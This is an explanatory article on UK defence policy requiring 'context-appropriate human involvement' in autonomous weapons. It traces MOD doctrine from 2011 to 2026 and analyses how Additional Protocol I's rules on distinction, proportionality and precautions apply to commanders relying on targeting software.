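# Human involvement in lethal decisions: British military doctrine and international law

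## What a human in the loop is, and where the rules come from

British defence policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The wording comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy paper on artificial intelligence (AI), and was still the government's position on 4 December 2026. The requirement covers weapons that can detect something, identify it as a target and fire at it, tasks that a soldier, sailor or pilot would otherwise do. People often shorten it to "a human in the loop", which strictly means that a person must approve each attack before it happens. The British wording does not require this, and much of the argument about it concerns the difference.

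The Ministry of Defence (MOD) gave two examples of human involvement. A person might supervise the weapon in real time, or people might control it by setting its operational parameters, which are limits such as where it may search and for what. In the second case, nobody needs to look at the particular target before the weapon strikes it. The MOD argued that always requiring real-time supervision could restrict some systems for no good reason. For example, the defences of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may have to open fire faster than a person could react. The MOD therefore considers the degree of autonomy and the type of human control case by case.

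When MPs have pressed for a firmer commitment, ministers have kept to the formula of "context-appropriate human involvement". James Cartlidge, then minister for defence procurement, used the phrase in the Commons on 26 June 2023, when the Conservative MP Theresa Villiers asked whether weapons should always be under direct human control, as Anews' *UK minister* (2023) reported. In a written answer on 23 April 2026, Luke Pollard, minister of state at the MOD, ruled out autonomous capabilities that operate without such involvement (Pollard, 2026, *Armed Forces*), but neither he nor Cartlidge promised that a person would approve every strike.

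Even so, many people believe Britain has promised this. In June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* relayed a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements for humans always to choose targets. The 2022 wording contains no such requirement. The officials may have meant normal practice or unpublished orders, or the summary may have overstated how strict the policy is.

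Other governments use similarly flexible adjectives. The United States refers to "appropriate levels of human judgement" and France to "appropriate control" by a commander, according to *'A moral red line'?*, a November 2026 Agence France-Presse report by Rabechault and Zamora.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human **in the loop**, a person must approve each attack before it happens. British forces have ordered the Switchblade 300, a small American flying munition that a soldier can carry in a backpack. Its manufacturer says an operator must approve a strike and can call it off if, for instance, a civilian walks into the area. This account comes from Tom Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which he submitted to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2023 as a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London.

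With a human **on the loop**, the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it. Phalanx, a gun that defends British naval vessels against missiles at short range, can work this way. Watts writes that, in its automatic mode, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. A sailor who is watching and can order it to hold fire is on the loop.

When a human is **out of the loop**, the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets with nobody able or required to approve or stop each attack. The simplest example is the anti-personnel mine, an old weapon that explodes when someone steps on it and needs no AI. More complex cases have begun to appear. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian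 deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement.

These terms describe a person's position during a particular use of a weapon, so the same weapon can move between them. If nobody is at the Phalanx console, or a missile is too fast for anyone to intervene, the human is out of the loop, whatever the manual calls it. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for MPs and peers, notes that one system may have several modes needing different amounts of human input. It gives the Dual Mode Brimstone missile as a British example of a weapon that can do more after launch. A crew can program the missile in advance to search a chosen area and to identify, track and strike vehicles there.

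None of the three positions exactly matches the British standard. The MOD accepts setting parameters as a form of control, so a weapon could comply with a human out of the loop at the moment of attack, provided that people had set suitable limits beforehand. How tight those limits must be depends on the case.

### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses almost the same definition, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war. Georgia Hinds told a UK parliamentary committee that the ICRC's test is whether the system selects and applies force to targets without human intervention.

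British ministers generally speak of "fully autonomous weapon systems", by which they mean something narrower than what the ICRC calls autonomous weapons. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK Government explained the term as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Under this definition, when Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, it is in effect promising to follow its own policy. British forces may still have weapons that the ICRC would call autonomous. Phalanx in automatic mode fits the ICRC's definition well enough, but MOD doctrine, since withdrawn, classed it as "automated". For reasons like this, Watts urged the government to adopt a definition close to the American one.

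A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or weapons but does not release a weapon. A witness at the hearing where Hinds spoke gave an example in which AI uses intelligence to identify a target, the target goes onto a list for engagement, and an ordinary piloted fighter jet carries out the attack. Only the identification is autonomous, and the jet would not look like an autonomous weapon to an observer.

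People confuse autonomous weapons with decision-support systems because both may use AI and both may affect who is killed. A person may have no part in an autonomous weapon's choice of a particular target, whereas decision support does involve a person, and the concern is how much that person contributes to the decision. In the report by Rabechault and Zamora, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what supervision would ensure that operators exercise their own judgement rather than merely act as a rubber stamp for the machine. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology had already warned in 2022 that unarmed software which helps to identify targets raises many of the same ethical issues as an armed system.

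The British sentence about human involvement refers to weapons, so read literally, it does not cover software that only makes recommendations. But the MOD has not treated such software as exempt from human control. Pollard (2026), again as minister of state, said in *Defence*, a written answer of 4 February, that using AI in targeting does not reduce the need for robust human judgement.

### The six steps of an attack

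Armed forces commonly break an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. At each step, machines can help and a person can have a task.

| Step | What happens | What a person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors or intelligence reports pick up a possible target | Choose where to look and for what |
| Fix | The force works out what the object is and exactly where | Check the identification against other evidence |
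| Track | Sensors follow it so that the position stays current | Notice changes, such as civilians arriving |
| Target | Staff match a weapon to the target and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians | Approve the attack, refuse it or ask for more information |
| Engage | The force releases the weapon, which strikes | Fire, or call the attack off while there is time |
| Assess | The force examines the result | Judge whether the attack worked, whom it harmed and whether to repeat it |

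In the fighter-jet example, software carries out the find step and perhaps the fix step, and people do the rest. According to the Switchblade's maker, the operator approves the strike and can still call it off during the engagement. Phalanx in automatic mode goes from find to engage by itself in seconds, and the crew's main decision comes before the first step, when they switch the mode on. A person who sets a weapon's search area also acts before the first step, and has to guess what the weapon will encounter there.

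Saying that a human is "involved" in an attack is of little use without specifying the step at which they are involved and their power to change the outcome. An officer who approves a strike at the fourth step may be relying entirely on an identification that software made at the second. The loop terms do not cover this reliance on software, because they describe only who controls the attack itself.

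Britain is also spending money on these steps. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan*, published in June 2026, describes a Digital Targeting Web that will connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". Sensors correspond roughly to the first three steps, deciders to the fourth and effectors to the fifth. The plan's stated aim is to strike faster than an adversary can. In his February answer, Pollard likewise said AI could improve speed, accuracy and consistency at multiple stages of the targeting cycle.

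### Law, policy, doctrine and orders

Several kinds of rule govern a British strike, and they differ in whom they bind and who can change them.

International law comes first. It consists of treaties, which bind the states that join them, and customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law obliges them. The part that governs conduct in armed conflict is international humanitarian law (IHL), which British forces call the law of armed conflict. The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, to which the UK is a party. Three of its rules matter throughout this subject:

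- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break the other two rules.

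Article 36 of the same treaty obliges states to check whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. None of these provisions mentions a loop or expressly requires a person to approve each strike, but it is harder to say whether they imply such a requirement.

Acts of Parliament bind members of the forces individually. Under the Armed Forces Act 2006, a service member who does abroad what would be a crime in England and Wales commits an offence, and the International Criminal Court Act 2001 brings war crimes into domestic law. These Acts apply whatever weapon the person used. In October 2022 the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology found no British legislation specific to military automation or AI, and in April 2026 Pollard still described autonomous capabilities without human involvement as something "the Department" rules out.

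The requirement for human involvement is found in policy, which binds the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and those who work for it. Besides the 2022 paper, this policy includes the MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, which gives staff instructions for developing and using AI. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice. JSP 936 bases the MOD's policy on "meaningful human control", a phrase from the international debate that means a person has enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. It treats context-appropriate human involvement as the way to exercise that control.

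Ministers can change policy without a vote in Parliament, which matters in practice because the ministers themselves have changed quickly. John Healey resigned as defence secretary on 11 June 2026 and Dan Jarvis succeeded him, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *Britain sets out a plan for future defense*. By 1 September Wes Streeting had the job, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The documents are also due for revision. The MOD committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, which made the first review due by November 2026, and its Defence Investment Plan promised new policy frameworks on dependable AI and its responsible use. In February 2026 the MOD also opened a review of the safety and operating regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems, and techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026) invited the trade association's members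 to comment on it.

Doctrine is the forces' published teaching on how to fight. It guides commanders, who may depart from it when they judge it necessary, and the MOD can withdraw it. The air power doctrine of November 2022 contains an assurance that the UK has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop them. Watts asked for clarification of that assurance because the forces had ordered the Switchblade. Such an assurance describes the government's position but does not specify who must approve a strike.

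Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom military personnel may use force. They usually cover one operation, so they may differ on the next, and governments seldom publish them in full. They cannot permit what the law forbids, but they can be stricter than both the law and policy. They may therefore require a commander to approve every strike, even though the 2022 wording would have allowed a weapon to work within preset limits.

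The MOD's 2022 paper took the view that weapons operating without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement could not satisfy the fundamental principles of IHL, which would make such involvement a legal requirement as well as a policy. If that is correct, removing the requirement from the policy would change little, because the law would still forbid using the weapon. But if the law allows a commander to rely on a machine that identifies targets and limits civilian harm well enough, the requirement rests on policy, and a later policy paper could drop it.

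## How the British requirement got its wording

The government has changed its wording on human control of weapons more than once. In 2011 the MOD thought an aircraft could attack without human approval and still be "entirely legal". By 2022 it was calling weapons without suitable human involvement unacceptable. But it also changed what it meant by autonomy and human control in that time, so the two positions are closer than they look.

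### The 2011 definition of autonomy

The history begins with *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 2/11), which the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) issued on 30 March 2011, when British crews were flying armed Reaper drones over Afghanistan. The MOD intended the note to stimulate debate and warned that it did not describe a consensus, but its definition of autonomy stayed in British doctrine for about a decade.

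The note separates automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows rules programmed in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", and would perceive its surroundings and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The MOD added that such a system would need the same level of situational understanding as a human.

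Two hypothetical aircraft searching for tanks show how the American and British definitions of autonomy differ. The first compares what its sensors detect with a stored pattern and fires when the match is close enough. The second understands that its commander wants to delay an armoured column, sees that the column has turned back and leaves it alone. Both are autonomous under the American definition, because each selects and attacks targets by itself, but only the second was autonomous under the British one. The MOD stated that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development met the British definition. It expected people to describe very complex future systems as autonomous, but British forces were to keep calling such a system automated if it followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

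The MOD also considered whether an aircraft could lawfully attack without human approval. It described an aircraft that patrols a given area, looks for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The MOD said it would be "only a small technical step" for the aircraft to fire based on its own sensors. The MOD thought this would be lawful if the controlling system properly assessed military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, and if the attack met the rules of engagement.

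The MOD did not expect it to be easy for a machine to attack lawfully on its own. Distinction and proportionality can require sophisticated judgement in ambiguous situations, and a machine would probably need some form of artificial intelligence, which most estimates then put five to fifteen years away. But where targets were easy to distinguish and little else was nearby, the MOD thought a degree of autonomous operation was "probably achievable now", citing data from two missiles, Brimstone and the radar-hunting ALARM. It did not then intend to develop systems that operated "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". Elsewhere in the same note, it described having a human in the loop as a legal requirement that was eroding, which is hard to reconcile with its view that a machine could lawfully attack alone.

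### A pledge about weapons that did not exist

Ministers soon went further than the note. On 26 March 2013, Lord Astor of Hever, then a junior defence minister, promised the Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". In a written answer earlier that month, he had said more specifically that no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets without involving a human in the command decision. That wording did not rule out defensive guns such as Phalanx.

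*Killer Robots* (2013), a briefing by Article 36, starts from the contradiction between the promise and the note. The British campaign group, named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, called British doctrine confused and asked what "human control" meant. It argued that setting some parameters for a weapon's mission could not be enough, because nobody envisaged even a fully autonomous weapon operating without a person doing that. It proposed that people planning an attack should know about the target area and why a particular object had come up as a target, that an operator should take a positive action to start the attack, and that these people should be accountable for the result. These requirements should apply to each attack. The group accepted that one attack might include several target objects, but did not explain precisely where one attack ends and the next begins, which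 matters for a weapon that can search for hours.

In August 2017 the MOD replaced the note with *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2), a guide for commanders and staff that left out the more speculative material. It repeated the example of the patrolling aircraft up to the attack that a human authorises, but omitted the sentences about the small technical step and its legality. It also turned Lord Astor's promise into doctrine by stating that weapons would always be under human control "as an absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority". A few defensive systems could operate in automatic modes, but a person would always be involved in setting the parameters.

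The MOD also stated in the 2017 publication that the UK did not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and had "no intention of developing them". But it kept almost word for word the 2011 definition of autonomy, under which a system had to understand a commander's intent. No machine could do that, so every weapon that Britain had or was likely to buy counted as merely automated, even if it selected its own targets, and the pledge ruled out none of them. The MOD wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all".

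Article 36 objected in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that such statements could appear progressive "without actually applying any constraint" on the development of increasingly autonomous weapons. That is a fair criticism of the pledge. The separate promise of human control did cover automated weapons, but the MOD could satisfy it by having a person set the limits of an automatic mode, the arrangement Article 36 had called insufficient in 2013.

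The definition also made it harder to discuss partly autonomous weapons. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence to a later Lords inquiry, Enemark noted that people sometimes defend a weapon on the grounds that it is not fully autonomous. Enemark, a professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, argued that this defence misses the point because giving AI more of a weapon's functions could reduce human control to an unacceptable level long before AI performed all of them.

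The MOD had reasons for its definition. In 2011 it chose the simplest definitions it could because it thought no wording would satisfy everyone. In 2017 it complained of "inaccurate reporting and misleading debate" and warned staff that manufacturers often described automated products as autonomous. It also linked its terms to its policy and its interpretation of international law.

The MOD explained its definition of autonomy more fully in a 2018 concept note on human-machine teaming, which Article 36 discussed in *Shifting definitions*. The MOD reasoned that even a simple mechanical device could be autonomous in a technical sense, but that autonomy in an ethical or legal sense implies agency, which no machine would possess in the foreseeable future. Its definition used the second sense. This is a sensible reason for refusing to treat a machine as responsible for an attack, but a poor one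 for using the same definition in a pledge about weapons, because someone deciding whether to buy a weapon needs a test that a real weapon could fail.

The concept note also suggested treating autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on how much of a task a machine can perform. Article 36 welcomed this and advised the government not to rush into a new definition. It wanted officials to specify what human control an attack needs. The House of Lords committee on AI, by contrast, wanted Britain to adopt the same definition as other countries, or a similar one. In April 2018, Mark Lancaster, then minister of state at the MOD, rejected calls to change the definition.

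### What changed in 2022

The government published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* on 15 June 2022. It applied to AI across defence, so the policy on weapons was no longer confined to doctrine about aircraft. The main text required context-appropriate human involvement, and an annex set out the Ministry of Defence's position on "lethal autonomous weapon systems", the term diplomats use.

The annex repeats the 2017 pledge about fully autonomous weapons, but ties it to the requirement for human involvement instead of the old definition. A weapon therefore no longer has to understand anyone's intentions to breach the policy, and even a fairly simple one could do so if people had too little involvement in its use. This was an improvement because the pledge could now restrict existing technology. The MOD later withdrew the 2017 publication as well and replaced it with *UK Air Power*, according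 to the UK Government's page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017).

In other respects the 2022 wording is looser. It does not repeat the exact promise that weapons would "always be under human control". The MOD wrote that people could exercise "satisfactory and rigorous human control" without always supervising a system in real time. Elsewhere in the annex, it opposed systems that lacked "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", although the requirement in the main text omits the word "meaningful".

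The legal argument changed too. In 2011 the MOD made legality depend on whether the machine properly assessed the principles of the law of armed conflict, but by 2022 it made legality depend on human involvement. The aircraft in the 2011 example might still pass the new test even if it fired without further human approval. Somebody had chosen the area for it to patrol and the type of target to look for, and this now counted as a form of control. The MOD could now describe an attack it had once called "without recourse to higher, human authority" as one within limits that a human had set.

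Outside experts had little influence over this part of the policy. The MOD consulted more than 100 people over 18 months on its ethical principles for AI and convened an advisory panel that included Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36. But the panel had no role in creating the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

### What the words require

The requirement begins with "there must be", so some human involvement is compulsory. How much depends on the words that follow.

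"Context-appropriate" means that the amount of human involvement varies with the situation. A weapon looking for warships in an empty stretch of sea may need little supervision, while the same sensors and software over a town may need a person to approve every shot. Enemark defended this variation, arguing that different systems could achieve meaningful human control in different ways, depending on the situation. The 2022 text gives no criteria for deciding how much involvement a context requires. The MOD promised to decide this case by case, using a systematic process much like its legal reviews of new weapons.

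Campaigners thought this gave the MOD too much discretion. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the end of the old definition but wrote that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". They listed factors widely considered necessary in the international debate. These were control over how long and over what area a system operates, and an understanding of the target profile, meaning the pattern that triggers an attack. Someone who does not know the profile cannot judge how often other things will match it. The policy mentions none of these factors and does not indicate whether a machine may identify people and fire on them automatically, a use that the campaigners and the ICRC want states to reject.

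"Involvement" is a broader word than "approval" or "control". By itself, it does not specify how much a person must know, how long they must have to think or whether they must be able to stop the attack. The surrounding text narrows it somewhat, because both of the MOD's examples, real-time supervision and the setting of parameters, are forms of control. The phrase "throughout their lifecycle" may mean that people must be involved at every stage, including the attack, or it may allow careful work by designers and testers to compensate for a smaller human role later.

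The phrase "identify, select and attack" describes a weapon that does all three. If a person selects the target and the weapon only steers itself there, the sentence does not strictly apply. The word "targets" covers people, vehicles and incoming missiles, so the text sets no higher standard for a weapon that attacks people.

The text leaves much to judgement, as three arrangements show. In the first, a person approves each shot. This easily satisfies the requirement, and may even fall outside it, because the person rather than the weapon makes the final selection. But if the person does not understand what they are approving, their involvement might not be "meaningful", as the annex requires.

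In the second, a person sets an area and a time limit, and the weapon chooses targets within them. The MOD's example of setting operational parameters covers this. Harpy, an Israeli munition, is a similar case. It flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. Enemark explained that Harpy cannot exceed a set time or leave set boundaries, but apparently cannot call off its attack if people unexpectedly come near the radar. Whether such limits are enough under the British text would depend on what is inside the boundary. Attacking a radar on a remote hilltop would be easier to justify than attacking one beside a block of flats.

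In the third, a person sets only a class of target, such as tanks, with no limit on where or for how long the weapon may search. The text does not expressly exclude this either, since a class of target is one of a system's operational parameters. But it would be hard to justify in most cases, because nobody can judge what involvement is appropriate to the context without knowing where the weapon will be or when it will attack. It would be harder to justify for a munition that can wait for days than for a missile that burns out within a minute of its launch towards a known tank column, because the missile's context is narrow even if its operator sets no further limits.

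The text therefore does not categorically exclude any of the three arrangements, though it gives the MOD good grounds to refuse the third. The only weapon it certainly excludes is one that nobody supervises or has set limits for, and Article 36 had observed in 2013 that nobody envisaged such a weapon. Any stricter restriction must come from the MOD's judgement of a particular case or from the ethical principles attached to the paper. One of those principles forbids deployment unless the person formally responsible is satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks.

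### Peers ask for more

Ministers have explained the phrase in two written answers to members of the Lords, HL2086 and HL5479. In one of the questions, a peer asked in September 2022 how the MOD would elaborate on context-appropriate human involvement so that officers had guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. Baroness Goldie answered for the MOD on 20 September that officials and military colleagues were exploring how to put the policy into practice, including "further elaboration" of the concept (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). In the meantime, she pointed to the legal reviews of new weapons, whose findings feed into the instructions for using each system. This was a partial answer, because a legal review can identify unlawful uses but does not necessarily settle what the policy requires beyond the law. More detailed instructions followed more than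 two years later in JSP 936.

The other answer, also on Parallel Parliament, responded to a question about whether the government still had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The MOD confirmed both points, then promised to ensure meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". The second statement omits the word "fully", so it covers weapons that the government had not renounced in the first. This is consistent with the 2022 policy, but someone who heard only the first statement could easily conclude that Britain had renounced all autonomous weapons.

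A longer examination began in January 2023, when the Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems at the suggestion of the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The committee heard from 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). It published its report, also called *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023.

UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare* reported that the committee wanted the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapon systems. Officials can apply such a definition to an actual weapon to decide whether a rule covers it. The old British definition had failed at this, and the 2022 paper had not supplied another. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) quotes the committee's recommendation that the government embed human control "at all stages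 of a system's lifecycle, from design to deployment". This leaves less room than the 2022 annex for careful design to make up for weak control during an attack. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee also wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons.

The government replied on 21 February 2024, and peers debated the report on 19 April. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), the Earl of Minto, then minister of state at the MOD, told them that the government agreed with the advice to proceed with caution. But it would not adopt the definition. Computer Weekly reported that the government saw no need for an operational definition because international humanitarian law already governed these weapons. It also reported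 that some peers in the debate wanted much more caution, while others feared that restraint would let adversaries get ahead.

The government's legal argument does not fully answer the committee. The law governs every weapon, including a rifle, but the requirement for context-appropriate human involvement applies only to some, and a definition would help officials decide which. The MOD had made a better argument in the 2022 annex, which warned that states would struggle to agree on definitions of full or partial autonomy and that new technology could make an agreement redundant. But a country can adopt a definition for its own forces without waiting for others, and the United States has had one since 2012.

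### The nuclear commitment and the text in 2026

In 2022 the government made a separate commitment to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control. This commitment does not appear in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and it is worded more firmly than the general requirement. It calls for control rather than involvement, and that control must be political, so officers or engineers could not satisfy it by setting a system's parameters. It also has no qualifier like "context-appropriate" that would let the standard vary with the circumstances. However, it does not necessarily keep AI out of the systems that warn of an attack or carry orders. The Lords committee wanted the government to go further by leading international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

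For other weapons, the June 2022 wording stayed in place after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024. There was no public sign of an amended or replacement paper by 4 December 2026.

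## What international humanitarian law asks of whoever decides on an attack

Existing law does not expressly require a person to approve every strike. But Additional Protocol I places some duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the states that negotiated it in the 1970s were evidently thinking of people. The most convincing reading is that a person must judge whether an attack is lawful before it starts. It is harder to say how much that one judgement may cover, because a weapon that searches for two hours may strike something nobody knew about at launch.

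The treaty's text appears in a schedule to the *Geneva Conventions Act 1957*. Only some of the treaty's rules on attacks specify who must follow them.

| Rule | What someone or something has to judge | Whom the text addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Whether the target is a fighter or a military objective | The parties to the conflict in Article 48, nobody in particular in the other two |
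| Doubt (Articles 50 and 52) | Whether enough doubt remains to presume that a person or object is civilian | Nobody in particular |
| People out of the fight (Article 41) | Whether an enemy has surrendered or is helpless | Nobody in particular |
| Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive | Nobody here, but Article 57 repeats the rule for those who plan or decide |
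| Precautions before an attack (Article 57(2)(a)) | Whether the target is lawful, which weapon and tactics to use, and whether to go ahead | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" |
| Cancelling or suspending (Article 57(2)(b)) | Whether new facts make the attack unlawful | Nobody in particular |

### Recognising a lawful target

Distinction requires judging an object's military role as well as recognising the object. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes to military action by its nature, but a school does so only while troops are using it, and software trained to recognise schools cannot determine this from the building alone. Civilians also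 lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and regain it when they stop.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2004), known as JSP 383, gives the example of a building that may be a military objective because the enemy has a headquarters there, but cease to be one the next day because the headquarters has moved. The MOD therefore wants staff to review target lists constantly. A program that matches what it sees against an old list would still treat the building as a target.

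The rule of distinction does not obviously require a human. Articles 51 and 52 prohibit attacks on civilians and civilian objects without specifying who or what must recognise them. If a machine could reliably tell fighters from civilians in the place where a commander used it, its attacks could satisfy the rule.

Reliability is difficult to establish, however, and the rules on doubt make it matter more. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Software often expresses doubt as a score, but the treaty gives no figure at which doubt begins. Good test results do not remove doubt either. Suppose an area contains 10 rocket launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries, and a program finds nine of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries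 for launchers. It classifies about 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly, yet 10 of the 19 vehicles it lists as launchers are lorries. Anyone relying on that list needs to know how common lorries are in the area as well as how the program performed in tests.

Article 41 protects enemies who are out of the fight because they have surrendered, been captured, or been left unable to defend themselves by wounds or sickness. Recognising a surrender may depend on a gesture and on whether the person is still fighting. The article also protects people whom an attacker should recognise as out of the fight in the circumstances, so a weapon's inability to detect raised hands would be a poor excuse. Under Article 42, aircrew who parachute from an aircraft in distress and land in enemy territory must have an opportunity to surrender, unless they are evidently engaging in a hostile act. A weapon that attacks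 people would have to wait for their response and interpret it, or its operators would have to keep it away from places where such aircrew might land.

### Weighing harm and taking precautions

The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) requires weighing expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, and the two have no common unit. A program can estimate how many people a bomb would kill in a particular building, but someone still has to decide what the advantage is worth, which depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal an hour before an enemy column reaches it but very little the day after. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that the advantage must be identifiable and flow directly from the attack, so a "pious hope" of improving the situation in the long run does not count.

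Commanders also have to allow for weapons malfunctioning. According to the same manual, the British air commander in the 1991 Gulf War twice vetoed targets because he thought a malfunction could cause severe collateral damage. The same reasoning applies to software errors. Someone who plans 100 strikes using a program that misidentifies one target in 50 should expect about two mistakes, even though nobody can predict which strikes will be affected.

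A British amendment makes this point slightly less clear. In 2004 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that attackers must consider an attack's "foreseeable effects", such as burning fuel from a military depot flowing into a residential area. In July 2011 the ministry changed "foreseeable" to "expected" in *The Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict Amendment 4* (2011). The new wording is closer to the treaty, but it could seem to require less of a commander who knows that software sometimes makes a certain error and does not expect it on this occasion. That reading would be generous to a commander who uses the software often.

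Article 57 sets out what attackers must do to comply with the prohibitions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. The article also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

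Unlike the basic prohibitions, these duties to verify, choose and refrain specify who must carry them out. The negotiating states disagreed about who that should be. Switzerland feared that the wording would burden junior personnel and planned to apply it only to high commands. Other delegations, including Austria and Sweden, had similar concerns. According to a 1987 commentary on the resulting provision, quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020), a large majority wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat in which a junior officer might have to make very serious decisions about civilians. The states were arguing about rank, which makes sense only if the decision-makers are people.

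Under the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) manual, anyone with any discretion over how to carry out an attack has these responsibilities, from a commander-in-chief to a soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. This test works quite well for an autonomous weapon, because whoever chooses the search area, the time limit and the type of target has discretion and so has to take the precautions. The weapon may also choose between targets, but the MOD was writing about people, and a machine's choice does not remove its users' discretion.

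Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, not just in attacks. Jensen cites the lawyers Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who argue that even an unarmed autonomous vehicle must be able to avoid injuring civilians. He also cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which experts including Jensen himself interpreted the rule for cyber operations. They concluded that people involved in an operation need to stay aware of the situation both while preparing it and while carrying it out. Jensen infers that operators must make sure an autonomous weapon can itself exercise constant care, though one could instead infer that somebody must watch the weapon for as long as it operates.

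### What Britain declared when it ratified

Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998 and attached statements about how it understood certain articles. *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998* records these statements, and the treaty must be read in line with them for the purposes of the 1957 Act. They cannot free Britain from customary law, which applies whatever reservations a state makes to a treaty. Several of the statements affect commanders who rely on software, though none mentions software.

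The UK understands "feasible" to mean "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. A commander therefore does not have to be certain before attacking. If missiles are seconds away, there may be no practicable way to check the software's output. If the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, the commander can probably send a drone to look, and should. Software can also make more precautions feasible, and a force with a program that quickly finds signs of civilians in surveillance footage would struggle to justify not using it.

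This is open to some abuse, because a force can create its own lack of time. If it designs a targeting process to produce a strike every minute, officers may no longer find it practicable to check each one. But the statement refers to all the circumstances, and a force that set itself an unnecessary timetable has a weaker excuse than one facing an incoming missile. The people who designed the process could also have built in precautions.

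Under another statement, commanders and others who plan, decide upon or carry out attacks have to act on their own assessment of the information, from any source, that is "reasonably available to them" when they decide. This protects a commander who sensibly relies on software that turns out to be wrong, because the test is what the commander could have known, not the result. But the commander still has to make an assessment. The software's output is only one source, and a commander who ignores a contrary report from a soldier near the target has not considered all the available information. Test results showing that the software performs badly in snow would also count as reasonably available if the force had them on file and could easily have given them to the commander.

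The MOD's manual originally referred to information "available" to the commander, and the 2011 amendment inserted "reasonably" to match the ratification statement. The manual does not require commanders to see targets for themselves. Whether they can personally verify the target is one factor to consider, alongside intelligence reports, aerial or satellite pictures, the rules of engagement and the risk to their own troops. Commanders have long relied on artillery spotters and intelligence staff. Relying on software differs mainly because a commander can ask a spotter what they saw and why they are sure, but may not be able to question a program in this way.

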